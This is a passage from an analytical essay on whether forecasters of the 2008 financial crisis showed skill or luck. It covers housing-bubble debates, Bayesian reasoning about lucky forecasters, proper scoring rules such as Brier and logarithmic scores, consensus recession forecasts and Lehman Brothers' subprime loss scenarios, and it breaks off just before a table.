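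Baker was one of the pessimists, as were Paul Krugman and Robert Shiller, though in 2003 Shiller was still cautious. He and Karl Case found that house prices had kept in line with incomes in most states, and saw only "elements of a speculative bubble" in some cities. Their best evidence was a survey of recent buyers. In San Francisco, buyers expected prices to rise by an average of 15.7% a year for ten years, which would have more than quadrupled them. (Another economist suggested that the buyers might not have understood compound growth.)

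The optimists had a serious argument. Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai objected in 2005 that comparing prices with rents ignores what it costs to own a house. They used this relation:

yearly rent = house price × user cost

user cost = interest + property tax − tax relief + maintenance + risk premium − expected rise in price

Each part of the user cost is a percentage of the house's price. If a house would rent for $10,000 a year and the user cost is 5%, a fair price is $200,000. If lower interest rates reduce the user cost to 4%, the fair price rises by 25%, to $250,000, without any bubble. Himmelberg and his co-authors did this calculation for 46 cities and found little sign of a bubble.

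Conversely, if buyers come to expect prices to rise by one percentage point less each year, the user cost goes from 5% to 6% and the fair price drops to about $167,000. The three economists assumed that prices in each city would keep rising at their average rate over the previous 25 years. That was a sensible assumption, but their estimates of fair prices depended heavily on it.

Other optimists were bolder. Margaret Hwang Smith and Gary Smith compared houses for sale with similar rentals in ten areas, and in 2006 found only one, San Mateo County in California, that looked clearly overpriced. They thought houses in Boston and Chicago were too cheap.

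Many agnostics had evidence of overpricing and chose not to rely on it. Joshua Gallin of the Federal Reserve found that when rents were low compared with prices, prices tended to grow slowly afterwards, but he thought there were too many caveats to call the boom a bubble. Morris Davis, Andreas Lehnert and Robert Martin calculated that if the ratio of rents to prices returned to its usual level by mid-2012, prices might fall by 3% a year from the end of 2006. The government index fell by 3.7% a year over that period. Their forecast was conditional and appeared in print only in 2008, when prices were already falling, but it was closer on size and timing than most of the forecasts that later made people famous.

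Gerardi and his co-authors think training explains much of the reluctance. Economists learn that asset prices are close to unpredictable, because if houses were obviously too expensive, investors would bet against them and the price would fall at once. Anyone who calls an asset overpriced therefore has to meet a high standard of proof. (The hedge fund manager John Paulson bet on prices returning to their trend and made a fortune, with reasoning that in the authors' view would have failed an undergraduate finance exam.)

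They also found that the few economists who argued forcefully for a bubble had often done so years before the peak, and had lost "a fair amount of credibility" by the time it came. They don't measure this loss, but it is easy to believe. People who heard in 2002 that prices would soon fall then saw them rise by half, so they had little reason to listen to the same forecasters in 2006. They would have been right to distrust Baker's timing, but his early warning didn't mean that houses were fairly priced.

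The review's scope is a weakness because academic journals publish slowly. Gallin's article came out in 2008 but used data that ended in 2003. Cabray Haines and Richard Rosen of the Chicago Fed, who were agnostic about whether there was a bubble, noted in 2007 that many studies from outside academia had firmly concluded there was one, and suggested that this was because those studies used newer data. The lack of agreement in the journals may therefore reflect publication delays more than what people could have known in 2006.

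### The bloggers' objections

Several bloggers attacked the review, and its authors replied in a post for the Atlanta Fed. Some critics said the optimists were right-wing ideologues who believed markets could not be wrong. The authors answered that Mayer, one of the optimists, was known for research on how sellers irrationally resist taking losses, so he was unlikely to think people in markets are always rational. But at the end of 2005, Mayer was confident enough to call people who predicted a collapse "Chicken Littles".

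Krugman objected that the evidence "just screamed bubble", and pointed to a graph of inflation-adjusted house prices. The authors replied that prices had risen sharply before without crashing. American house prices rose by 60% after inflation between 1942 and 1947 and then stayed high. But the authors also explain that this rise only made up for a long period of unusually low prices. The boom of the 2000s, by contrast, took prices far above anything in the previous century.

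They also doubted that California had a bubble in the late 1980s, because even after the recent crash, home prices there were about 20% above their 1980s peak. This is a poor test, because prices can eventually pass their old peak even after a bubble. FRED's *S&P Cotality Case-Shiller U.S. National Home Price Index* was about 80% above its 2006 peak in September 2026, without adjusting for inflation, and hardly anyone would conclude from this that there was no bubble in 2006.

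Other bloggers said the authors were making excuses for economists. The authors replied that they were doing the opposite. They argued that economists had no tools for agreeing on whether a bubble existed while it was happening, so governments should stop waiting for agreement and make sure banks could survive a steep fall in prices.

### Useless to a trader, useful to a regulator

An early warning can ruin a trader and still help a regulator. Sumner rejects this. Traders and regulators can read the same magazines, he argues, so if nobody can make money from *The Economist*'s forecasts, a regulator who follows them might as well throw darts. He also worries about what a regulator would have done. If the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in 2003, America might have slid into deflation as Japan did. (He accepts that somewhat higher rates would probably have been better in 2004 and 2005.)

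He is right about interest rates, but a regulator has other tools, and some of them don't require predicting when a crash will come. A trader who bets against house builders loses money for as long as the boom lasts, and Sumner says anyone who did this in May 2003 would have gone bankrupt. A rule that makes lenders ask for bigger deposits also has a downside, because some families have to wait longer to buy, but it doesn't fail if the crash comes late.

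Being early is even an advantage here, because a rule about deposits only affects new loans. On the old Case-Shiller index, someone who bought an average house in the summer of 2002 with a 20% deposit would have had a house worth about 2% less than they paid at the worst point of the slump, which was still more than the loan. Someone who bought at the peak with the same deposit would have had a house worth 35% less than they paid, and couldn't have repaid the loan by selling it. Between those dates lenders made many of the loans that later failed, often with no deposit, and a regulator who had listened to Baker could have stopped some of them.

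Suppose a hypothetical deposit rule costs the country $10 billion a year and would save $200 billion in a crash. The IMF found that 40% of housing booms ended in a bust, so the expected saving is $80 billion. That would pay for eight years of the rule, and Baker was four years early. A regulator who acted on every warning in every country would still waste a lot of money on false alarms.

Gerardi and his co-authors would go further. They want banks and homeowners to be able to survive a 30% fall in house prices over three years, whether or not anyone is warning of one. Baker's paper would have made little difference in a country that already had rules to ensure this, but America didn't have them in 2002, and the paper was a good reason to introduce them.

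### "Within years" and "the foreseeable future"

Someone who warns of a crisis without giving a date can't be shown to have been early. Bezemer excluded Raghuram Rajan and Claudio Borio for giving no date, but he accepted Eric Janszen's forecast of a recession "within years" and Kurt Richebächer's forecast of a housing bust in "the foreseeable future", although neither set a year by which the event had to happen.

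"Within years" is an especially safe forecast for a recession. Ten American recessions began between 1948 and 2001, or about one every six years. If they came at random at that rate, a forecast of a recession within three years would be right about 40% of the time, and a forecast of one within ten years would be right more than 80% of the time. Richebächer was already forecasting the housing bust in 2001, when house prices were lower than at the bottom of the slump, even on the old Case-Shiller index.

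Slate's *Predicting a Crash Years in Advance Is Unimpressive* (2013) complains about a similar case, an investor who got credit for predicting the housing collapse years before it came. The writer says that if he predicted a stock market crash "soon", and people made money for another 40 months before it happened, this would only show that markets sometimes crash. He also gives the example of China, where well-informed people told him in 2009 that the economy was a bubble about to crash and were still saying so in 2013. Chinese property did start a long slump in 2021, so some of those people can presumably now say they predicted it.

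Bezemer could have applied the same rule to everyone. If he required dated forecasts, he should have excluded Janszen ("within years") and Richebächer ("foreseeable future") along with Rajan and Borio. If he accepted undated warnings, Rajan and Borio had a strong claim to be included, because they described how the financial system could go wrong and not just that it would. A regulator could have learned more from Borio's passage about firms running short of funding than from a prediction of recession in the foreseeable future.

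### Right about the bubble, wrong about the coasts

Krugman's timing was good. In August 2005, about a year before the peak, he divided the United States into "Flatland", the middle of the country, where builders can always put up more houses, and the "Zoned Zone" along the coasts, where planning rules and crowding make building hard. He wrote that "a housing bubble can't even get started" in Flatland.

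Gerardi and his co-authors show that some of the most extreme booms and busts happened in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which are surrounded by land to build on. Across 81 cities, differences in how easy it was to build explained only about 30% of the variation in price rises between 2002 and 2005. They add, fairly, that the boom in Phoenix and Las Vegas strengthened the case for a bubble, because buyers were paying far more than it cost to build another house nearby.

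Krugman was wrong about where bubbles can form, but he still deserves most of the credit for the warning, because the obvious response, requiring larger deposits from home buyers everywhere, would have worked anyway. His mistake would have mattered if a regulator had tightened lending only on the coasts and missed Phoenix and Las Vegas.

### The dollar crisis that did not come

Many leading economists made a much bigger mistake, the historian Adam Tooze argues in *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. He says a large and influential group of mainstream economists predicted a different crisis from the one that happened, contrary to the usual complaint that they predicted nothing.

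They were worried about America's trade and budget deficits. The United States was buying far more from the world than it sold, and foreign governments, above all China's, were lending it the difference by buying trillions of dollars of American assets. They feared that if these creditors lost patience and sold, the dollar would plunge and American interest rates would jump, which at worst would bring on a general financial collapse. Baker shared part of the worry. In his 2002 paper, he called the dollar a bubble too, and predicted that its fall would push up inflation.

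The dollar did drift down for several years, but the Chinese did not sell. When panic came, investors everywhere wanted US government debt because it seemed safe, and the dollar rose. Instead, lending collapsed between banks, mostly American and European ones.

Tooze thinks economists missed this because they looked at net flows of money between countries. A German bank, for example, might borrow $100 billion for three months from American investment funds and use it to buy $100 billion of American mortgage securities. The money flows out of America and back in, so the net flow is zero and the trade figures show nothing unusual. But if the funds refuse to renew the loan, the bank must find $100 billion at once or sell the securities for whatever it can get. Banks in this position need dollars urgently, which helps explain why the dollar rose.

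America's trade deficit with the eurozone was modest, so anyone watching trade balances had no reason to look at European banks. Tooze concedes that the national accounts always balance, but says they "tell us next to nothing about causality". This is also a problem for Bezemer's argument, because Godley's three-sector equation uses the current account deficit, a net figure that would be the same whether or not German banks were borrowing in New York. More detailed accounts could include such loans, but only if someone thought to add them.

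In the economists' defence, Tooze suggests that China may not have sold because their warnings had made officials careful. Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, went to great lengths to reassure Beijing, and the economist Brad Setser joked that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were "too Chinese to fail". It would be unfair to call a warning a false positive if it led people to prevent the disaster. But Tooze points out that if China had sold, frightened investors would still have wanted US government debt, and central banks would have bought the rest. So the predicted crash in the dollar would probably not have happened even without the warnings.

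An investor who believed the warnings and sold dollars would have lost money in the autumn of 2008. An official who believed them would have watched China and tried to reduce the budget deficit, but neither step would have kept the banks funded. These economists were right that America was borrowing dangerously, but they deserve little credit for foreseeing the panic, because preparing for the crisis they predicted would hardly have helped with the one that happened.

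### Roubini's two predictions

Nouriel Roubini predicted both crises. In February 2005 he and Setser published a paper on the risk that foreign central banks would stop financing the American deficit and cause a hard landing for the economy in 2005 or 2006. No hard landing happened in either year, so the forecast was a false positive.

Also in 2005, according to Bezemer, Roubini forecast that house prices would probably fall by at least 30% after inflation in three years. Between the end of 2005 and the end of 2008, the old Case-Shiller index fell by 25%, or about 31% after inflation, so Roubini was right by that measure. The government index fell by only 4%, or about 11% after inflation, so by that measure he was far too pessimistic. If the three years start earlier in 2005, his forecast looks worse on both indexes.

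In August 2006 he said the housing slump was enough to cause a recession, and he repeated the warning at the IMF the next month. The recession began in December 2007, about sixteen months after the August statement.

Setser defends Roubini's record in *Nouriel Roubini gets a medal*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations. He writes that Roubini held to three views when they were unpopular: houses were far too expensive, the financial system was heavily exposed to a fall in house prices, and the damage would spread through America and abroad. In January 2007 the *Financial Times* ran an interview with a senior IMF official under the headline "Big risks to global economy receding". Setser admits that he wavered around that time and says that Roubini did not.

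He acknowledges that Roubini's attention moved over the years from the foreign deficit to housing and the banks. But he thinks Roubini consistently believed that America was borrowing too much from the rest of the world to pay for government deficits, consumption and suburban houses, and that this would end very badly.

Setser is not a neutral witness. As he says in the post, he had worked for Roubini and written a book with him, and he also co-wrote the dollar warning. Refusing to waver is weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster who ignored the evidence wouldn't waver either. The belief itself is also so broad that a run on the dollar, a housing crash or a government debt crisis would each have seemed to confirm it.

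The better argument for Roubini is that he publicly shifted his emphasis to housing before the recession. Anyone who listened to him in August 2006 would have had more than a year to prepare. He should get full credit for that forecast, but the dollar crisis he predicted should still count as a miss. Setser's argument would excuse the 2005 miss because it came from the same gloomy view of American borrowing as the successful 2006 forecast.

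## How can skill be told from luck?

Suppose that 200 commentators write about the economy, that none has any insight into crises, and that each has a 5% chance of announcing a crash in a given year. In a year when a crash comes, about ten will have announced it. Those ten have good reason to remind people of their public, dated forecasts, while the other 190 have no reason to bring the subject up. Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Freakonomics that economists who talked about the financial crisis ahead of time "harp on it constantly".

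Reading the ten commentators' earlier forecasts helps, but only to a limited extent. Over twenty years with a single crash, each commentator has a 38% chance of giving no warning in the nineteen quiet years and a 5% chance of giving one in the year of the crash. The chance of doing both is about 1.9%, so nearly four of the 200 should have a perfect record by luck alone.

### What one hit is worth

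Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the chance that someone who announced the crash has real skill:

chance of skill = (s × h) ÷ (s × h + (1 − s) × g)

Here s is the share of commentators who have skill, h is the chance that a skilled commentator announces a crash that is on its way, and g is the chance that an unskilled one announces a crash in any given year. Suppose that ten of the 200 have skill (s = 5%) and that each of them has an even chance of seeing the crash coming (h = 50%). The result then depends on g:

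| How often unskilled commentators announce a crash (g) | Skilled people who called it | Unskilled people who called it | Chance that someone who called it has skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of years | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| 20% of years | 5 | 38 | 12% |
| 50% of years | 5 | 95 | 5% |

In the last row, the hit is no evidence of skill, because the chance of skill is 5%, the same as before the crash. Unskilled commentators announce crashes as often in quiet years as in bad ones, so g is also their false positive rate. Someone who knows only the hits can't tell which row applies. Bezemer answers the stopped-clock problem by saying that his twelve shared a theory, but that doesn't establish which row applies.

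Old newsletters can fairly quickly rule out that a forecaster habitually predicts crashes. Someone who predicts a crash in half of all years has less than one chance in a thousand of predicting none during ten years without a crash. Telling a skilled forecaster from someone who guesses occasionally and gets lucky takes much longer. If unskilled commentators predict a crash in 5% of years, a second correct prediction would raise the probability that a forecaster is skilled from 34% to 84%, but the country may not have a second crisis for decades.

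### Scoring every year

Counting hits and false positives treats a forecaster who says 55% the same as one who says 95%. A scoring rule can tell them apart, because it calculates a measure of accuracy from the forecast probability and the outcome. Most of the forecasts on Bezemer's list can't be scored this way because they don't give a probability. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context. Forecasters who don't set a fixed date can also say that they were only wrong about the timing and that the event will happen eventually.

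The two best-known scoring rules for yes-or-no events are the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, and the logarithmic score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower is better on both, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all the forecasts. Take twenty years with one crash. A forecaster who says 90% every year gets a Brier score of 0.81 in each of the nineteen quiet years and 0.01 in the crash year, which averages 0.77. One who says 5% every year gets 0.0025 in each quiet year and about 0.90 in the crash year, for an average of 0.0475. Two more forecasters make useful comparisons:

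| Forecast | Brier, all 20 years | Brier, crash year only | Logarithmic, all 20 years | Logarithmic, crash year only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every year | 0.77 | 0.01 | 2.19 | 0.11 |
| 5% every year | 0.0475 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| 0% every year | 0.05 | 1.00 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 40% in the crash year and two quiet years, otherwise 5% | 0.036 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

The forecaster who says 5% every year has no ability to spot a crash, but easily beats the permanent pessimist by repeating the base rate. A low Brier score is therefore not enough to show skill, and it should be compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate. The last forecaster beats that score, but only by about 0.01. If the same three warnings had all come in quiet years, the forecaster's score would have been 0.071, worse than the base rate's. With one crash in the record, our assessment of this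 forecaster depends almost entirely on one year.

The two rules give very different scores to a forecaster who says 0% every year. The Brier score ranks this forecaster just behind the one who says 5%, while the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for having called the crash impossible. The logarithmic score is better if we care about the difference between "very unlikely" and "impossible", as we should with rare disasters. But under this score, a single careless forecast of 0% outweighs a lifetime of good forecasts if the event happens.

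### The forecaster's dilemma

In the crash year alone, the order of the first two forecasters reverses, with the pessimist scoring 0.01 and the base-rate forecaster 0.90. That is also the year journalists write about. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy, and even the most skilled forecaster will look bad.

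Their examples include the praise for economists who had predicted the 2008 crisis and the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, a charge a seismologist could have avoided by warning of a deadly earthquake every week. The Supreme Court did not acquit the scientists until 2015.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the trap with a simulation. They drew 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a random part with twice the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. The "unconditional" forecaster doesn't know it and always forecasts the long-run average, zero. The "extremist" also knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is absurd because fewer than one outcome in a hundred is above 2.5.

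| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Anyone who judged forecasters only on the highest outcomes would choose the extremist. The reversal disappeared when Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of the outcome large compared with the random part. We can therefore judge astronomers safely enough by whether they predicted a rare eclipse, but financial crises are much less predictable, even after a credit boom.

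Lerch and colleagues explain why scoring every year but counting the crash years more heavily doesn't solve the problem. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, but they stop being proper once the weight depends on the outcome. If a crash year counts ten times as much as a quiet one, a forecaster who believes the chance of a crash is 5% will get the best expected Brier score by saying 34%.

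They recommend scoring forecasts in all years, but weighting the part that concerns extremes. For GDP, a forecaster would state the probability that growth falls below −1%, below −2% and so on. The judge works out a Brier score for each threshold every year and gives weight only to the extreme thresholds. A forecaster who keeps putting a high probability on a slump is therefore penalized in every year without one. On a score of this kind, the perfect forecaster got 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

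This remedy easily identifies the extremist, but it barely separates the perfect forecaster from the ignorant one, because extremes are rare. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that the weighted rules were generally no better than the ordinary logarithmic score at identifying the better forecast. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a crash will come this year, the ordinary Brier score over all years is enough.

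Missing a crash is far worse than raising a false alarm, but that difference should affect how regulators act on forecasts, not how forecasts are scored. The hypothetical deposit rule that costs $10 billion a year and saves $200 billion in a crash is worth having whenever the yearly chance of a crash is above 5%. A regulator can therefore act on an honest forecast of 10% without anyone inflating it to 90%.

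Even a proper scoring rule encourages exaggeration if only the winner gets a prize. In a theoretical paper summarised in LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes*, Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler argue that forecasters competing for rank do best by stating more extreme probabilities than they believe. Suppose 100 forecasters all think the chance of a crash is 10%. If they all say so, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning the prize in a draw. If one of them says 90% instead, that forecaster has a 10% chance of winning, because they win outright if the crash comes. The Revere Award had 97 nominees and did not use a scoring rule.

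### Denrell and Fang's bold forecasters

No real forecaster behaves quite like the extremist in the simulation. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang examined whether real people who correctly call extreme events are good forecasters in general. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), they argue that such a success may be a sign of poor judgement.

In their model of forecasting, extreme outcomes are very rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information will seldom predict one. Forecasters who overreact to signals will predict them more often, so they will be over-represented among the people who get one right. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warned that "forecasters of the year" awards could go to "a procession of cranks".

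For example, suppose inflation varies around its normal level with a variance of 1, and forecasters see a signal equal to the true figure plus noise, also with a variance of 1. The best forecast is half as far from normal as the signal, because on average half of any unusual reading is noise. Careful forecasters who do this have an average squared error of 0.5, while overreacting forecasters who take the signal at face value have an average squared error of 1. Now suppose inflation ends up 3 above normal, which happens about once in 700 periods. In such periods the careful forecasters' average squared error is 2.5 and the overreacting forecasters' is still 1, so the overreacting forecasters will get the public credit.

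Two laboratory experiments gave results consistent with the model. The summary accompanying an interview with Denrell (2013), *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, says that people in the lab who made wild bets that paid off were remembered for their hits but were on average the worst predictors. In Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Denrell says the wild predictions came from people with a high tolerance for risk and little wish to conform.

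Denrell and Fang then examined professional economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation, taken from a regular survey in *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2002 to July 2005. According to RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), an outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record of all, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

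Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who made the most accurate forecast in the last period of the data. Sohn predicted high inflation when most economists expected it to be low, and credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Denrell concludes from this that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". He thinks even two are more likely to be a fluke. On the invented figures for the 200 commentators, he would be wrong about that if unskilled people announced a crash in 5% of years, but right if they did so in 20% of years, because someone with two hits would then have only a 25% chance of being skilled.

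An unsigned review on the investors' website Daily Speculations objects that the study used only three years of data, and that the data were about ten years old when the interview appeared. The study found a correlation of 0.53 between an economist's share of correct extreme forecasts and that economist's average error, but the reviewer thinks a link of this kind would arise by chance. This objection has some merit, since anyone whose forecasts are often far from the average will have both more hits and bigger misses. But Denrell and Fang make the same point, and it is a good reason not to rank people by their hits, whether or not the bold ones have any insight.

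The short period causes a bigger problem than the reviewer mentions. The United States had no recession between July 2002 and July 2005, so the study couldn't test whether any economist was good at predicting one. The study's "extreme" outcomes were also fairly mild. If the average forecast for inflation was 2%, then 2.4% counted as extreme. People who overreact to small movements in inflation may well overreact to signs of a crisis, but the survey data can't confirm it.

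Forecasters can also be bold because they know more. If the noise in the invented example had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the best forecast would be 91% of the signal, nearly as bold as the overreacting forecasters'. A correct extreme forecast could therefore come from someone who is well informed or someone who overreacts, and Denrell and Fang's data suggest that in the *Journal*'s survey it usually came from the latter. To tell which John Paulson or Dean Baker was, we would have to look at the rest of their forecasts.

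### How often the consensus catches a recession

Denrell advises listening to people with decent but unexceptional records. In economics, that roughly means following the consensus, the average of many professional forecasts, which is very bad at foreseeing recessions.

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, checked consensus forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, and found 153 of them among 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 12%. This is how many the forecasters caught as time went on:

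| Date of the forecast | Recessions caught, out of 153 | False positives, out of 1,153 other years | Share of recession forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

In 35 of the 153 recession years, the consensus still expected growth in October. Of the 70 recessions before the Great Recession, the consensus had predicted none by April of the year before each one. In January 2008, when the recession had already begun, it expected the American economy to grow by about 3% in 2009. Output fell by 2.6% that year.

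The IMF's forecasts were hardly any different, with six recessions caught by April of the year before and 14 false positives. Its record looks even worse in a count quoted by Mother Jones, in which the IMF's April forecasts for the following year predicted none of the 220 cases between 1999 and 2014 when an economy grew one year and shrank the next. This count leaves out the second year of a long recession, which is easier to predict because the economy is already shrinking. Andrew Brigden, an economist at Fathom Consulting, said in BNN Bloomberg (2019) that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a rich country's recession more than a few months ahead.

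The consensus forecast did avoid false positives. It predicted recessions so rarely that when the April consensus predicted one for the following year, the chance of a recession was about three times the base rate. Scientific American's *Financial Flimflam* recalls the economist Paul Samuelson's 1966 joke that Wall Street had predicted nine of the last five recessions. He was mocking the stock market, but five hits, four false positives and no misses would be a far better record than the economists' own.

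An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may miss recessions because they lack the information to foresee them, or because they lack the incentive, since a false alarm could hurt their reputation more than a correct call would help it. They found that forecasters missed booms too. Even in December of a boom year, the forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. They take this as some evidence that forecasters lack information. But economists who are afraid to stand out would also avoid forecasting booms, so the result doesn't rule out a lack of incentive.

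These figures make individual forecasters look worse than they were. A consensus is an average, and a few people who expect a recession can't make it negative by themselves. The forecasts are also single growth figures without probabilities. An economist who saw a 30% chance of recession would usually still have forecast growth. If the recession came, that economist would have been counted as missing it, despite having a better Brier score than one who saw a 5% chance.

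The 153 recessions also provide fewer than 153 independent tests of forecasting skill. Ahir and Loungani note in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* that nearly 50 countries were in recession in 2009 alone, so a single judgment about whether a worldwide slump was coming would have earned a forecaster dozens of hits or dozens of misses.

### Statistical warning models

A statistical model is easier to test than a commentator because researchers can apply the same rule to every country and year, including years without a crisis, and count the false positives.

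Greenwood and colleagues use a simple rule. A country enters the household "red zone" when its three-year growth in household credit is in the top fifth of historical experience and its three-year growth in house prices is in the top third. A crisis then began within three years in 37% of cases. A similar zone for businesses uses business credit and share prices. Greenwood (2024) describes the data as covering 42 countries from 1950 to 2016.

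Such a rule would raise many false positives and also miss many crises. Suppose countries spend a tenth of their time in a red zone, and a crisis follows 40% of the time there and 7% of the time elsewhere, the normal-times figure. Out of 100 three-year periods, ten would carry a warning, and four of those would end in a crisis. About six more crises would come in the 90 periods without a warning. The one-tenth is invented, and the rule would catch more crises if the share were larger. The rule would still be well worth having, because a country in the red zone would be nearly six times as likely to have a crisis as one outside it.

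Greenwood and colleagues used data that included the 2008 crisis, and they chose which variables to combine knowing that an American boom in mortgages and house prices had ended in disaster. The data also include crises from other decades and countries, which makes it less likely that their rule only describes 2008, but how well it predicts crises after 2016 is a stricter test.

Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel had much less success in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (2009). They compared 107 countries to see whether anything measurable in 2006 or earlier could explain which ones the crisis hit hardest. They measured the damage by combining the 2008 changes in each country's GDP, stock market, credit rating and exchange rate. They tried more than sixty possible causes, including financial regulation, rising house and share prices, and foreign reserves.

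Rose and Spiegel could not link most of the commonly cited causes to how badly different countries were hit. This made them sceptical of early-warning systems, which have the harder task of predicting when a crisis will come. In a 2011 update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, they tried other measures and samples and again found few clear, reliable indicators. Richer countries seemed to suffer more, and countries with current account surpluses seemed better protected. The second finding slightly supports the economists who had worried about current account deficits, though the dollar crash they expected never came.

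These results seem to conflict with those of Greenwood and colleagues because the two teams asked different questions. Greenwood and colleagues looked for the conditions in which financial crises begin, while Rose and Spiegel looked for what made countries suffer in 2008. Many countries suffered from a crisis that began elsewhere. A country with no housing boom could still be hurt if it lost export orders or if its banks had bought American mortgage securities. Rose and Spiegel deliberately left such contagion out of their analysis, so a country's own house prices were unlikely to explain its losses.

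Their result casts serious doubt on any claim to have foreseen the whole course of the crisis, including which countries would suffer. It casts much less doubt on claims like Baker's that American house prices were too high and that their fall would hurt the American economy.

### How long a record it takes

Specialists in forecasting tournaments, where many people give probabilities for the same questions, have a standard way to find skilled forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise an organiser with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that will be answered within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. Denrell applies a similar standard when he accepts that Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, is probably skilled. Silver called all 50 states correctly in 2012 without straying far from what others were saying.

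A forecaster who gave one probability a year for a crash in the United States would need a century to make 100 forecasts. Questions about unemployment, inflation and share prices would produce plenty of answers within a year, but skill at answering them may not carry over to crises. Consensus forecasts of growth do well in normal years, but they predicted only five of 153 recessions.

A better test would cover many countries. If each of 42 countries has a 7% chance of entering a crisis within three years, about one will enter a crisis each year on average. Estimating each country's probability every year for ten years would give 420 forecasts and about ten crises to score them on, although several of those crises might belong to the same international panic. Eight of Bezemer's twelve wrote mainly about the United States, which has had one such crisis since the 1990s.

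## What do bankers' own forecasts and the winning bets show?

Most of the people on Bezemer's list gave no probabilities, but some analysts at investment banks did. In August 2005, about a year before American house prices peaked, two analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated how much investors in subprime loans would lose under five different paths for house prices, and how likely each path was. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, reproduce the figures, which cover a pool of loans from the second half of 2005:

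| Lehman's name for the scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| (No name) | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

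Each row gives a forecast for one scenario and the probability assigned to that scenario. House prices did fall, so we can compare the bottom row with what happened. By February 2012, JPMorgan analysts expected losses of about 22% on a group of deals that mostly held loans from the same half-year.

The meltdown scenario was too mild, at least on the old Case-Shiller index, which fell by about 9% a year between the end of 2005 and the end of 2008. In Lehman's table, each five-point drop in yearly price growth adds about six percentage points to losses, so extending it to a fall of 9% a year gives a loss of about 22%. The match is partly luck, because the government index fell much less over those three years, and prices kept falling afterwards, whereas Lehman's scenario assumed they would recover. Still, the analysts had a good idea of what a housing crash would do to subprime loans.

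They had plenty of data. Each month, banks that sold these securities published the payment record of every loan, and most investors used a program called Intex to calculate payments on each security from assumptions about the loans. Analysts at other banks reached similar conclusions. A UBS presentation from the autumn of 2005 was subtitled "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices".

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making sense of the subprime crisis*, read many such reports and found that analysts generally understood how disastrous a fall in house prices would be, but thought it unlikely. They also tested how much a forecaster could have learned from data that ended in 2004, using property records from Massachusetts, where house prices had fallen by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992. In the records up to 2004, buyers with subprime loans were about 3.4 times as likely as other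 buyers to lose their homes to foreclosure, and when the years to 2007 were included, they were 7.3 times as likely. A forecaster in 2004 could therefore have seen that subprime loans were riskier, but would have underestimated by how much.

### Where the forecast went wrong

Multiplying each loss in Lehman's table by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected loss:

0.15 × 1.4% + 0.15 × 3.2% + 0.50 × 5.6% + 0.15 × 11.1% + 0.05 × 17.1% = 6.0%

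Subprime borrowers paid several percentage points more interest than borrowers with good credit. If the extra interest came to 9% of the loans over their lifetime (an invented figure), an investor who accepted Lehman's probabilities would expect to come out about 3% ahead, and would buy.

Investors did not share the losses equally. Banks divided each pool into slices, or tranches. The lowest-rated slices took the first losses, and the slices with the top rating, AAA, took the last. Foote and colleagues report that on Lehman's analysis the pessimistic scenario was enough to cause write-offs of the lowest-rated slices. If we raise the probability of a meltdown and shrink the other four probabilities in proportion, the results change like this:

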